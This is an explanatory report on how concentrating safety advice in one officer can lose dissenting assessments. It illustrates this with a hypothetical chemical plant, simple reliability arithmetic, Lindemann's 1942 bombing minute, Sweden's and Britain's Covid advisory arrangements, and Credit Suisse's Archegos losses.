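# Dissenting safety assessments when one officer or function controls the advice

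## What changes when safety advice runs through one officer

Organisations that do dangerous work usually separate the people who want to go ahead from the people who judge whether it is safe. Banks have traders and risk departments, space agencies have programme managers and safety engineers, and governments have ministers and scientific advisers. A single officer, adviser or team usually collects the safety findings, forms a view and reports it to the decision-makers, who seldom hear from each assessor individually. This report calls that arrangement concentrated advice.

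When one officer controls the safety advice, it is clear who is responsible for a safety judgement, but the decision-maker learns of a disagreement among the experts only if the officer passes it on. A dissenting assessment is a reasoned safety judgement that disagrees with the official one and goes to someone able to act on it. This excludes casual complaints and memos that the officer never passes on.

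### Advice, sign-off, veto and override

A hypothetical chemical company has one plant. Its board of directors appoints the chief executive. Two people report to the chief executive: the head of operations, who runs the plant and has production targets to meet, and the safety officer, who manages six engineers. The company wants to restart a reactor after repairs.

The engineers inspect the repairs and tell the safety officer what they found. The officer then tells the chief executive whether a restart looks safe. Both are giving advice, which the recipient is free to reject. If the company's rules also require the officer to state formally, under their own name, that the reactor is safe enough to run, that statement is a sign-off. A missing sign-off does not necessarily prevent a restart. The officer has a veto only if the reactor may not start without the sign-off. An override is a decision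 to proceed against the advice of the person or body responsible for assessing safety, such as the chief executive restarting the reactor after the officer has advised against it.

The strength of a veto depends on who can set it aside and whether that person has to give reasons in writing. The officer's refusal may bind the head of operations but not the chief executive, or the chief executive but not the board. Some organisations require two approvals. At the AI developer Anthropic, for example, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive jointly approve risk assessments.

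Now suppose one of the six engineers thinks the repair is bad. She can report this only to the safety officer. If the officer agrees with her, her objection becomes the official advice, but if not, the officer tells the chief executive that the restart is safe, and the chief executive goes ahead. This isn't an override, because the chief executive followed the official advice. A company can therefore never override its safety officer and still restart reactors against the judgement of the engineer who knows them best.

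### The three lines model

Many organisations follow the three lines model, which divides risk work between the units that take risks, a function that oversees them, and internal audit. In the chemical company, the first line is the head of operations and the plant staff, who are responsible for the risk and run the daily controls. The second line is the safety officer and the engineers, who monitor and challenge the plant staff. The third line, internal audit, would be new to the organisation chart. It checks the company's controls and reports to the board rather than to management.

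The model grew out of practice in finance. According to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), an article by the risk-management software seller Protecht, Britain's Financial Services Authority noted in 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, made the model widely known with a position paper in 2013, and the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, referred to it in its governance principles of 2015. The IIA dropped the word "defence" in its *Three Lines Model* of 2020, and *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applied the older version to artificial intelligence. The current text, dated 8 July 2026, is in the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026). According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026), by the accountant Mims, it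 keeps the core structure, in which auditors give assurance and advice but have no management responsibility or authority to decide.

The model gives limited help to the engineer who objected to the bad weld. Internal audit can reach the board without going through the safety officer or the chief executive. But auditors mostly check whether a control works, for instance whether the officer reviewed the repair as the procedure requires. They do not usually form their own opinion of the weld, and they have no veto. An audit may well find her objection in the officer's files, but possibly months after the restart. The model also allows the second line to present a single view, so a company can have all three lines while one officer still controls the safety advice.

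The route to the board also depends on who runs internal audit. The IIA accepts that the chief audit executive may take on second-line duties if safeguards protect the audit function's independence. Protecht objects that a companion statement on risk management legitimises broad audit involvement in work that risk functions commonly do, and that safeguards do not resolve every concern about people reviewing their own work. Protecht sells to risk departments and so has an interest in where the line between audit and risk is drawn, but the concern is sound, because if one person heads both safety and internal audit, an engineer who goes to audit to bypass the safety officer will reach the same person.

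### The case for one officer, and the case against

The usual reason for having one officer control safety advice is that it makes that person clearly responsible, and it is a good reason. If a reactor explodes, investigators know whom to question. The officer knows this beforehand and so has a strong reason to inspect the welds carefully. If a committee of seven shares the duty, each member can assume that another member checked them.

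Speed matters too. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) list the hours members spend deciding as a drawback of committees, and they weigh the cost of evaluation against the gains from evaluating more thoroughly. In some emergencies, such as a reactor overheating, the delay in assembling a quorum is itself a hazard.

A single senior officer also has more standing to refuse. Stopping a restart costs money and annoys powerful people, who can dismiss a junior engineer's objection as an opinion. A refusal is more likely to be taken seriously when it comes from a senior officer who has direct access to the chief executive and seldom refuses. Having one safety adviser also prevents the chief executive from listening only to the most agreeable of several advisers of equal rank. Finally, one officer who reads every report is better placed to notice that three defects,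 each tolerable alone, are intolerable together.

All of these advantages assume a good officer. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied the appointment of managers in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* and found that quality varies more over time in a more centralised system, even though a highly capable decision-maker does a great deal of good there. Safety advice differs from appointments, but the reasoning seems to carry over, because an excellent officer improves every safety decision the company makes and a poor or compromised one makes them all worse.

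The officer may be competent but wrong about a weld, and nobody who receives the advice can then catch the error. Or the officer may have something to lose by reporting a problem, since promotion and budget probably depend on people who want the reactor running. The chief executive cannot easily tell either case from one in which the advice is sound, because a report that mentions no objections reads the same whether no engineer objected or the officer left an objection out. When one officer controls the advice, engineers also adjust what they say to suit that officer.

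### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss a real hazard with probability q = 0.2 (an invented figure), and either can stop the activity. A hazard then gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, that happens with probability q², or 0.04.

Errors are rarely independent. Two assessors may miss the same hazard because they share data, assumptions, incentives or a boss, a tendency called correlated error. Write ρ for the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. Each miss is a yes-or-no event with variance q(1−q), so the covariance between them is ρq(1−q), and the probability that both miss is

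q² + ρq(1−q).

At ρ = 0.5 this comes to 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. At ρ = 1 it is 0.20, the same as with one person.

Reviewers also raise false alarms. If each of two reviewers objects to a safe activity with probability 0.1 and either can stop it, they will stop it needlessly with probability 0.19 if their false alarms are independent, or 0.145 if their false alarms have a correlation of 0.5. The company could instead require both to object before an activity stops. Needless stops would then be rare, but independent reviewers would let a hazard through with probability 0.36, because it would get through if either of them missed it.

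| Rule | Missed hazards, independent errors | Missed hazards, ρ = 0.5 | Needless stops, independent errors | Needless stops, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Either of two can stop | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.145 |
| Both must object | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.055 |

Whether a second reviewer is worth having depends on how much worse a missed hazard is than a needless stop. If one restart in a hundred is dangerous, then over 10,000 restarts an independent second reviewer with the power to stop prevents 16 more dangerous restarts and causes 891 more needless stops. Ignoring wages, that is worthwhile if a missed hazard is at least 56 times as bad as a needless stop. A reactor explosion is easily that bad, but a late software update may not be. If the reviewers' errors are equally correlated for missed hazards and needless stops, the threshold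 stays the same because both effects shrink in proportion, but the smaller benefit makes the second reviewer's wages harder to justify.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) analyses the same trade-off for whole economies. In its terms, a project in a hierarchy needs approval at one level and then again at the next, while in a polyarchy several units decide separately and any one of them can take the project on. Hierarchies let through fewer bad projects than polyarchies but turn away more good ones. If the restart is the project, the rule that either reviewer can stop it makes a hierarchy, and the rule that both must object to stop it makes a polyarchy.

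The word "hierarchy" can mislead here. The chemical company looks like one on paper, with the engineer below the officer, but the engineer cannot stop the restart. She can only send the officer a warning, and the officer may disagree with it. The reactor restart should have to pass two checks, but in this company the objection has to pass them instead. If the officer examines only what the engineers raise, a warning must pass two screenings to reach the chief executive. The probability that it does is 0.36, which is worse than with a single reviewer working alone.

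### Four ways to lose a dissent

The calculation assumes that a reviewer who sees a hazard says so and that the decision-maker hears it. Often one or the other fails.

**Staff stay silent.** In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued that strong forces in many organisations cause employees to withhold information about potential problems. They trace this to managers' fear of negative feedback and to seldom-stated beliefs that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. Where decisions are highly centralised and upward channels are few, staff come to share the view that management does not want their opinions. Concentrated safety advice, at its worst, fits this description. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account by the same researchers, adds that top managers may then mistake the silence for consensus.

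Of the working MBA students whom Morrison and Milliken interviewed, 85 percent had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. Fear is only part of the explanation. In a related study, most of the 40 employees had kept concerns from their supervisors, and their third most common reason was the belief that speaking up would change nothing, according to an extract in NYU Stern's *Research in the News*. The two figures probably overlap, and neither measures how often people withhold safety warnings, because the concerns ranged from workflow to ethics.

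Withholding concerns can raise the miss rate as much as correlated errors do. If two reviewers each independently spot 80% of hazards, but the second mentions only half of those they spot, the miss rate is 0.2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.12. This is the same as for two reviewers who mention every hazard they spot but whose errors correlate at 0.5.

**Staff report what the superior already thinks.** Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this can happen without any bullying, simply because an employer reasonably wants a worker to put in effort. The economist Robin Hanson explains the mechanism in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias. Suppose a boss wants to know the highest safe pressure in a reactor. He has a rough estimate, and an engineer can make a better one if she works hard. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, he can judge her work only by comparing her answer with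 his, so he rewards her for coming close. She then gains by finding out what he thinks. If her tests point to 40 bar and she knows he believes in 50, reporting 46 earns her a larger reward than an honest 40.

Safety work fits the model's key assumption rather well, because a company that heeds a warning and cancels the restart usually never finds out whether the reactor would have failed. That leaves the boss's opinion as the main yardstick. Prendergast also concluded that firms may do best to give up incentive pay in order to keep workers honest, and that the desire to conform is likely to make decisions more centralised. This suggests a loop in which reports that echo the boss contain little news, which gives the boss less reason to share decisions.

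Other economists have questioned how much of this is inevitable. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a well-designed contract can induce both effort and truthful reports, at least in theory. Hanson instead points out that in the model a boss should hide his opinion until the engineer has finished, yet real bosses with yes-men around them tend to announce theirs. He suspects this is because they have bosses too, who would think less of a manager whose own staff disagreed with him.

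Hiring more advisers does not necessarily solve the problem. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, found that competition between employees can itself push them towards preconceived notions. Picking an adviser who wants nearly the same things as the decision-maker is not enough either. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, modelled an adviser who shares the decision-maker's preferences among projects but gives no weight to the value of choosing none of them. Such an adviser may recommend the project that looks better even when both parties would gain from another. A safety officer who wants the chief executive to keep taking her advice could easily do the same.

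**The officer leaves the dissent out.** Here the engineer has seen the problem, written it down and reported it to the officer. The officer has five favourable reports and one unfavourable one, and writes that the team considers the restart safe. This need not be dishonest, since chief executives like short summaries and the officer may sincerely believe that the sixth engineer is mistaken. But a chief executive who knew the team was split might have asked for another test. Encouraging staff to speak up would not prevent this failure, because the engineer did speak up.

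**The dissenter loses access or employment.** Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, describe employees who fear that a manager will respond to bad news by undermining their ability to work in the organisation. A company can fire an engineer who dissents, or it can stop inviting her to reviews or cut her off from the test data, which makes her later objections less well informed and easier to dismiss. Either way, the company loses her judgement on this restart and every later one. Morrison and Milliken note that if someone dissents and then misses a promotion for unrelated reasons, word may spread among colleagues that the company punishes critics.

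### Two kinds of red team

One common way to get a second assessment is to commission a red team, a group told to attack a system, plan or argument. The term covers two very different jobs.

A red team can attack either a system or the argument that the system is safe. At a reactor, a team attacking the system tries to make the reactor fail and reports any failures it causes. It might feed false readings to the control room, or simulate a stuck valve to see whether the automatic shutdown works. A team attacking the safety argument reads the case for restarting the reactor and may never visit the plant. It looks for a step that does not hold, such as a pressure test done at the wrong temperature or a failure rate taken from a different type of valve.

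Confusing an attack on the system with an attack on the safety argument is dangerous because a system attack that finds nothing tends to be cited in the argument as evidence of safety. How reassuring it is that "the red team could not trigger a failure" depends on how long the team had, what it was allowed to touch and whether its members knew the plant. People attacking the argument should ask about these limits. But they work largely from evidence that the officer's own staff collected, so they can share the staff's blind spots, whereas a system attack produces new evidence.

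Psychologists have run laboratory experiments on assigned critics and sincere dissenters, but it also matters whom a red team reports to. If it reports to the safety officer, its findings reach the chief executive through the same summary as everyone else's, and the officer can leave them out just as easily.

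## One scientific adviser to government: Britain in 1942 and Sweden in 2020

Ministers can rarely check scientific advice themselves, so they depend on whoever brings it to them. During the Second World War, Winston Churchill relied heavily on one scientist, his friend Frederick Lindemann. In 2020, the Swedish government relied on one agency to judge how to respond to Covid-19. Other scientists objected openly in both countries, but both governments kept following their usual adviser.

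### Lindemann's bombing minute

Lindemann, a physicist who became Lord Cherwell in 1941, ran a Statistical Section that collected figures on the war for Churchill. According to the Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of his papers, *F.A. Lindemann, Lord Cherwell* (2024), the section's work reached Churchill as a personal minute from Lindemann, often with a draft for Churchill to sign and send to the minister concerned. His staff depended on him to be heard, much as the chemical company's engineers depended on their safety officer.

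Lindemann's friendship with Churchill had caused trouble before the war, when the chemist Henry Tizard was leading government research on air defence. In a letter to Lindemann, now in the Churchill papers under the title *Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee*, Tizard complained that Lindemann's private criticisms had led Churchill to attack the committee in writing without first asking for Tizard's views.

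But Lindemann also brought Churchill evidence that was unwelcome to the Royal Air Force (RAF). In 1941 he had an assistant, David Bensusan-Butt, compare 633 target photographs with what bomber crews claimed to have hit. Only about a third of the crews who reported an attack had come within five miles of the target. Senior RAF commanders disputed the statistics. An official without Lindemann's access would probably have struggled to get such a finding to the prime minister.

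By the following spring, critics were asking whether the bomber force deserved so much of the country's resources. Lindemann's minute to Churchill of 30 March 1942 argued that it did. He started from German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns, where one ton of bombs on a built-up area had on average demolished 20 to 40 homes and made 100 to 200 people homeless. Each new British bomber would fly about 14 sorties in its life and carry about three tons each time, so it would drop roughly 40 tons and could make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. Lindemann expected factories to turn out about 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of their total load fell on built-up areas, that would come to

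10,000 × 40 × 0.5 = 200,000 tons,

which at his rate per ton is enough to make 20 to 40 million people homeless. About 22 million Germans lived in the 58 towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Lindemann concluded that bombing could drive most of them, about a third of the German population, out of their homes.

Lindemann's last step concerned morale. He wrote that people seemed to mind losing their homes more than having friends or even relatives killed. Hull had shown signs of strain after losing a tenth of its houses, and Britain could do ten times as much harm to each German town. He had little doubt that this would break the people's spirit.

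This was the weakest step. Lindemann had drawn on a survey of Hull and Birmingham by the scientists J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman, who had answered his questions while they were still working on it. They issued their own report on 8 April, nine days after Lindemann had given Churchill his interpretation of the survey in the minute. They had found anxiety, but no mass antisocial behaviour and no measurable effect on the health of either town.

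### Tizard's and Blackett's objections

Tizard wrote to Lindemann in April to question the figures. He expected 7,000 bombers instead of 10,000 and thought it unlikely that more than a quarter of the bombs would land on target, partly because new navigational aids would not be ready before 1943. The table applies his two corrections and keeps Lindemann's other figures.

| | Lindemann | With Tizard's corrections |
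|---|---|---|
| Bombers built by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Tons dropped per bomber over its life | 40 | 40 |
| Share falling on built-up areas | 50% | 25% |
| Tons falling on built-up areas | 200,000 | 70,000 |
| People made homeless | 20–40 million | 7–14 million |

These corrections alone show that Lindemann's result was almost three times too high. According to the novelist C. P. Snow, who later made the quarrel famous, Tizard himself judged it five times too high. Patrick Blackett, a physicist who directed operational research for the navy, put the overestimate at 600 percent. Tizard also told Lindemann, in a minute of 20 April 1942, that the policy could not be decisive before mid-1943.

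Early results favoured the critics. On the night of 28 March, two days before the minute, the RAF bombed Lübeck in clear skies under a nearly full moon. The official history published by the Government of Canada counts the raid as an outstanding success. The aircraft carried 303 tons of bombs, and the raid made 15,000 people homeless. That is about 50 people per ton, half of Lindemann's lower figure. Some bombs must have missed the town, and one raid is weak evidence, but crews could seldom expect better conditions. The bomber force also grew far more slowly than planned. According to the RAF history hosted by ibiblio, it had about 600 aircraft in early 1942 and only about 200 more by the end of January 1943.

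Neither man changed the decision, partly because the Air Ministry had already made most of it. On 14 February, six weeks before Lindemann wrote his minute, the ministry had ordered the bombing of German cities to break civilian morale. The RAF's leaders welcomed the minute, which helped them defend that policy against the other services. The air secretary, Archibald Sinclair, told Churchill in a minute of 6 April 1942 that the calculation was "simple, clear and convincing", although bomber production would first have to meet certain conditions.

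Lindemann also seemed to have independent support. In a minute to Norman Bottomley of 2 April 1942, J. W. Baker wrote that Lindemann's estimate of the tonnage needed differed only slightly from one by Arthur Tedder, a senior RAF commander. The Air Staff had produced a similar calculation in September 1941, but like Lindemann's, it was based on the damage to British cities. If those raids were a poor guide to Germany, both calculations would be wrong for the same reason. Because of this risk of correlated error, their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

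Tizard also did not oppose the bombing policy outright. He believed that a much smaller offensive could tie down German defences just as well. Yet he wrote to Sinclair on 20 April 1942 that he did not disagree with the policy, but that it would need to be carried out on a much larger scale to succeed. This made it easy for Lindemann to reply, in a letter of 22 April, that even the damage implied by Tizard's low figures would be catastrophic for Germany. With 7 to 14 million people homeless, that was a fair point, but it did not settle whether the aircraft would have been more useful elsewhere.

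Lindemann did not keep the dispute from the government either. A. V. Hill, a scientist and member of Parliament, had attacked the bombing policy in the House of Commons, saying that Britain lost about as much production in the worst month of German bombing as it did over the Easter holidays. The Cabinet asked a High Court judge, John Singleton, to examine the competing views. He reported on 20 May that if Russia could hold Germany on land, he doubted Germany would withstand 12 or 18 months of intensified bombing. Singleton was independent of both sides, but he was a lawyer and the dispute was about statistics.

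### Snow's argument and its critics

Snow told the story in *Science and Government* (1961) and used it to warn against a single scientific overlord, because politicians cannot judge a lone scientist's work and so adopt his mistakes. He also described how bitter the quarrel became, and wrote that opponents called Tizard a defeatist.

Historians have given Lindemann a smaller part. Norman Longmate, in *The Bombers* (1983), treats the minute as only part of the reason the bombing policy prevailed. Max Hastings, in *Bomber Command*, describes an argument that was more about whether bombing was the best use of resources than about whether it could devastate Germany. Snow's account is also imprecise in places. In a passage quoted on the site justquotes, he says that the minute called for bombing working-class houses and promised that this would destroy half of all houses in towns of more than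 50,000 people. The published text of the minute mentions neither working-class houses nor a target of half of all houses, and it counts only towns of more than 100,000.

The letters and minutes of April 1942 support the historians' view that Cherwell's access to Churchill did not create the bombing policy. Removing him would probably not have stopped it. Snow's warning still holds, but more narrowly. Cherwell could tell the prime minister what a survey showed before the people who did it had reported, and Tizard sent his corrections to Cherwell and Sinclair, who both wanted the policy to go ahead. Requiring that Churchill see the critics' figures beside Cherwell's would have taken almost no effort.

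### Sweden's dependence on one agency

Sweden had no equivalent of Lindemann in 2020, but its Public Health Agency had a good deal of autonomy and a very broad remit. According to The Local's *What's the Coronavirus Commission?*, Johan Carlson was the agency's director-general and was formally responsible for its assessments. Foreign newspapers usually presented the Swedish strategy as the work of Anders Tegnell, the state epidemiologist, who explained it to the public.

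The government set up a commission in June 2020 to examine how the country handled the pandemic. It had eight members, including professors of economics and political science, according to Euronews (2022). In its final report, the Coronavirus Commission (2022) found that the government had "too one-sided a dependence" on the agency's assessments, for which one person, the director-general, was ultimately responsible. It called this unsatisfactory for decision-making in a serious crisis.

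Much could be lost in the procedure the commission described. The agency's staff weighed disease control against other aspects of public health and consulted the county medical officers. The director-general then settled the agency's position, which went to the government as a request or a recommendation, so ministers received advice in which the competing considerations had already been weighed. The agency's information then went to the health ministry, which collated it for the rest of government. The secretariat that coordinated crisis management was in the justice ministry and could not get information directly from the health agencies.

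On 14 April 2020, 22 researchers from outside the agency wrote in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that the agency had failed and that politicians should step in. Tegnell replied that their death figures were wrong. Three days after the article, the agency appointed an advisory reference group. The Coronavirus Commission noted that the agency had already decided its overall approach by then, and that the group met too seldom to make full use of its expertise. The commission thought the agency should have sought a wider range of views, including critical ones.

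The commission also blamed ministers, because they had accepted the agency's assessments "largely uncritically" until late autumn 2020. It acknowledged that a government cannot rule on scientific controversies, but thought ministers should have heard the different views, if only to learn how uncertain the agency's advice was. The health minister, Lena Hallengren, told The Local she rejected this part of the report.

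A second source of information did not always help. In July 2020 the government asked the agency for three scenarios covering a whole year, and on 8 October ministers received information that pointed to a worse outcome than the agency's worst case. The commission said that ministers should have introduced and planned further measures at once. They did not ask for regular analyses until late November, when a second wave was well under way.

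The commission proposed separating the advice from the decision. It wanted stronger central leadership in a crisis, with a new body able to give public authorities binding instructions, but it also wanted the government to receive evidence from more than one authority. These aims are compatible, because a government can make one person responsible for deciding and still require several people to advise that person.

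### What Sweden's death figures can show

Bloomberg's *Swedish Covid Inquiry Finds Fault With Nation’s Initial Response* (2022) reported that Sweden had one of the lowest rates of excess mortality (deaths above the normal level for the period) in Europe over 2020 and 2021. At times in the spring of 2020, however, its death rate was among the highest in Europe. Both defenders and critics of the agency can therefore cite mortality figures in support of their view.

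Neither is much evidence for or against the advisory arrangement. Many things affect how many people die in a pandemic, and the agency's advice was mixed. The commission thought Sweden was right to rely mainly on voluntary measures and to keep schools for younger children open. But it thought the first measures were too few and too late, and that the agency should have recommended masks indoors once supplies allowed. The two-year figure also covers two different arrangements, because from late autumn 2020 the government began to introduce some measures without waiting for the agency to ask.

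A single outcome would be weak evidence even without these complications. In the earlier example, one reviewer misses 20 percent of hazards and two partly correlated reviewers miss 12 percent. If an observer initially thinks a country is equally likely to have either system, seeing it catch a hazard lowers the probability that it has the one-reviewer system only from 50 to 48 percent. Seeing it miss one raises that probability from 50 to about 63 percent. A failure is more informative than a success, but it would take many cases to tell the two systems apart, and countries have few pandemics.

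It makes more sense to judge the decisions by what the decision-makers knew or could have found out, as the commission did. The commission's earlier report, *Sweden in the pandemic* (2021), concluded that infections had probably risen considerably faster in March 2020 than the authorities' data showed at the time, so the agency deserves some allowance. A second adviser using the same data might well have missed the faster rise too. The government has less of an excuse, because it knew that the science was uncertain and still relied mainly on its own expert agencies for its assessments. Low excess mortality does not change the fact that ministers would have been slow to find out if the agency had been badly wrong about everything.

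### Britain's committees and their consensus

Governments can consult committees to avoid depending on one person, and by 2020 Britain had many. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) usually met only once an emergency had begun, and between emergencies several standing groups advised on particular kinds of disease. Hallett (2024), *Module 1*, the first report from Baroness Hallett's public inquiry into Britain's handling of the pandemic, shows that this system could also deliver a single, wrong view.

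She found that the Cabinet Office, the health department and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had made the same three mistakes. They believed the country was well prepared for a pandemic, thought preparing for influenza would be enough, and did not consider in advance how well measures such as restrictions on social contact would work. An international index had made this worse by ranking Britain second in the world for health security in 2019. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, testified that officials had assured him the country was among the best placed to respond.

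Many witnesses blamed groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Jenny Harries, then chief executive of the UK Health Security Agency, and the public-health historian Claas Kirchhelle rejected that explanation. Hallett accepted it in part, but pointed out that the word describes an outcome without explaining its causes.

Her evidence suggests a more ordinary cause: officials chose the questions. Peter Horby, who chaired the group on new respiratory viruses, said that the health department largely commissioned the content of its meetings and did not encourage members to look further. A department that sets every question can narrow the advice without suppressing any of the answers. Another member, the virologist Wendy Barclay, said that set tasks filled their agendas. She had assumed that other groups were discussing the wider issues, but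 did not know whether they were. Members of a single committee can each leave an issue to the others, and the same can happen between committees.

Jonathan Van-Tam, a former chair of the same group, did not see this as a fault and said that a government committee should confine itself to its brief. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, preferred that a fifth of the time go to matters the government had not raised, and Hallett agreed with him.

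But Whitty defended consensus advice itself. He said that SAGE's consensus usually set out a range of possibilities and the uncertainties, and that asking ministers to choose between rival scientific views during an emergency would not help them. This is a serious objection to simply adding advisers. Hallett answered that this may be true during an emergency, but that ministers have time to hear disagreement beforehand. She wanted them to ask for the debate as well as the conclusion. Jeremy Hunt, a former foreign and health secretary, gave her the example of William Hague, his predecessor at the Foreign Office, who had told officials that he wanted to hear of any disagreement. Such an instruction is easy to give and does not require a second committee, but it works only if officials know about the disagreement and pass it on.

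Hallett also recommended using red teams from outside government and the Civil Service to challenge the principles, evidence, policies and advice behind the government's emergency plans. She wanted ministers to hear their views. The Ministry of Defence had already published guidance on red teams in 2010. Groups with a similar role had helped with national risk assessments in 2014, 2016 and 2019, but at least one of them had a narrow remit and little say in what it examined. Outside challengers can end up answering only the questions officials give them, as the standing committees did.

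The government replied in January 2025, agreeing that red teams were useful and promising a stronger central capability. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* observed that the reply did not mention bringing in people from outside. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* response accepted the principle of scrutiny from outside the Civil Service. In April the Cabinet Office (2025) wrote to Hallett that a review of national resilience would address how to bring in more independent scrutiny.

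In its July update, the UK government (2025) said it planned a red-team pilot that autumn, as part of an assessment of the country's ability to respond to emergencies, and a full assessment in January and February 2026. It had also set up five groups of outside experts to question the assumptions in the national risk assessment, with three more to follow. The Government Office for Science would then lead a wider red-teaming capability, due in autumn 2026. The Cabinet Office and the departments in charge of particular risks could use it case by case to test their plans, but a department that wrongly believed its plan was sound would have little reason to do so.

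## Credit Suisse: risk and compliance under one officer

Like ministers, the directors of a large bank depend on other people's assessments. In March 2021 the Swiss bank Credit Suisse closed four funds linked to the financier Lex Greensill, in which clients had invested about $10 billion. Within weeks it also lost about $5.5 billion when an American investment firm, Archegos Capital Management, could not pay what it owed. One executive, Lara Warner, was then in charge of both risk, which judges how much the bank could lose, and compliance, which checks that it follows the rules. Both functions belong to the second line in the three lines model. The dates and documents give only limited support to the view that merging them caused the losses.

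### Warner's posts and the merger

Warner was chief financial officer of the investment bank from 2010 to 2015 and also its chief operating officer from 2013, according to Harvard Kennedy School. She then ran compliance and regulatory affairs until early 2019, according to the Milken Institute's *Lara Warner*. On 26 February 2019 Credit Suisse made her group chief risk officer and gave compliance to Lydie Hudson, as Miller (2019) reported for Reuters.

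Risk and compliance therefore had different heads for the next 17 months. On 30 July 2020 Credit Suisse (2020) announced that Warner would run both from 1 August. On 18 March 2021, a week before Archegos collapsed, she signed a bank filing as chief risk and compliance officer (Credit Suisse, 2021). The trade publication Compliance Week, which had covered the merger of the two functions (Nicodemus, 2020), reported on 6 April 2021 that Warner had left the bank.

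Credit Suisse then split risk and compliance between two officers again. It hired David Wildermuth from Goldman Sachs as chief risk officer. Its head of internal audit, Rafael Lopez Lorenzo, became chief compliance officer on 1 October 2021 (Halftermeyer, *Credit Suisse names chief compliance officer after twin scandals*).

The bank had ordinary reasons for the merger. It expected less duplication, better coordination and faster decisions. It also saw "significant efficiency potential" at a time when it hoped to save about 400 million Swiss francs a year across the group. Credit Suisse later added that a single function could rank financial and non-financial risks together. This is a version of the argument that one officer who reads every report can spot a dangerous combination of small defects.

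### How Archegos outgrew its limits

After the collapse, the board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. The lawyers and their advisers conducted over 80 interviews and collected more than 10 million documents. Credit Suisse's resulting *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) is unusually frank. But four directors from the group and its subsidiaries oversaw the work, so its account of how little the bank's leaders knew deserves some caution.

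Archegos managed the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang, and bet on shares largely through swaps. In these swaps, the bank pays the client if the shares rise, and the client pays the bank if they fall. The client also deposits money, called margin, to protect the bank if the client cannot pay. In 2019 Archegos asked for lower margins, saying that another bank offered them, and Credit Suisse cut them from an average of 20 percent to a standard rate of 7.5 percent.

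The deposit was also fixed in dollars for the life of the swap, so Credit Suisse had proportionally less protection against a fall as the shares rose. If Archegos put down $7.50 on $100 of shares and the price rose to $150, the deposit would cover only 5 percent of the new value, and the bank would already have paid Archegos the $50 gain.

The bank's credit risk managers, who were independent of the business, set two kinds of limit. One applied to potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, ignoring the worst 5 percent of outcomes. The other applied to the loss in a sudden crash, after deducting margin. In the usual scenario, share prices fell 30 percent in developed markets and 45 percent in emerging ones.

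| Date | Measure | Limit | Exposure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2020 | Potential exposure | $20 million | $203 million | Credit risk managers asked whether the business was comfortable with the margins, and it said yes |
| 22 July 2020 | Crash scenario | $250 million | $828 million | Staff discussed a new margin scheme but never introduced it |
| 24 August 2020 | Potential exposure | $20 million | $528 million | Credit risk managers objected to new bets on rising prices at the existing margins |
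| 29 September 2020 | Milder crash scenario | $250 million | $395 million | A senior committee discussed Archegos but set no deadline |
| 27 January 2021 | Potential exposure | $20 million, raised to $50 million in February | $721 million | Staff spent about a week checking that the figure was right |

Staff had some reason to distrust the potential exposure figures. The bank had changed how it calculated them in January 2020, and errors had distorted some results. The model could also greatly understate exposure. On 5 March 2021, three weeks before the default, it put the potential exposure to Archegos at about $220,000. But the crash scenario did not depend on that model, and Archegos exceeded its scenario limit almost every week from mid-July 2020.

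The bank sometimes responded by relaxing the test. At the end of August 2020 the business asked to use a milder scenario, with a 20 percent fall in developed markets, and the credit risk managers agreed. Archegos exceeded the limit under that scenario too. In their annual review a few months later, the same managers downgraded Archegos's credit rating but raised both of its limits. The new limit on potential exposure was five times what the bank's guidance allowed for a fund with that rating.

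### The analyst's warning and the committee

The business had its own risk team, Prime Services Risk, which set margins and dealt with clients. Its head died in an accident in February 2020. The bank replaced him with a sales executive who had looked after the Archegos account and had never held a risk job.

On 3 September 2020, the credit risk analyst who covered Archegos complained to his supervisor about this team. He wrote that everyone he would "trust to have a backbone" had left and that a salesperson was running it. The supervisor agreed that the team was not doing enough about Archegos. They then asked the team for an update, and it said it was making progress.

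The analyst had sent a reasoned dissenting assessment to someone more senior. Unlike the chemical company's safety officer, his supervisor did not disagree with the warning or hide it. But credit risk managers set the limits and Prime Services Risk set the margins, so his complaint led back to the people he was complaining about.

The credit risk managers could also raise concerns through a committee that reviewed risky clients, co-chaired by the investment bank's chief risk officer and chief operating officer. Credit Suisse set up the committee after it lost $214 million on a hedge fund called Malachite in March 2020 and internal audit found that staff had paid too little attention to breaches of the fund's limits. The managers got Archegos onto the agenda of the committee's first meeting, on 29 September.

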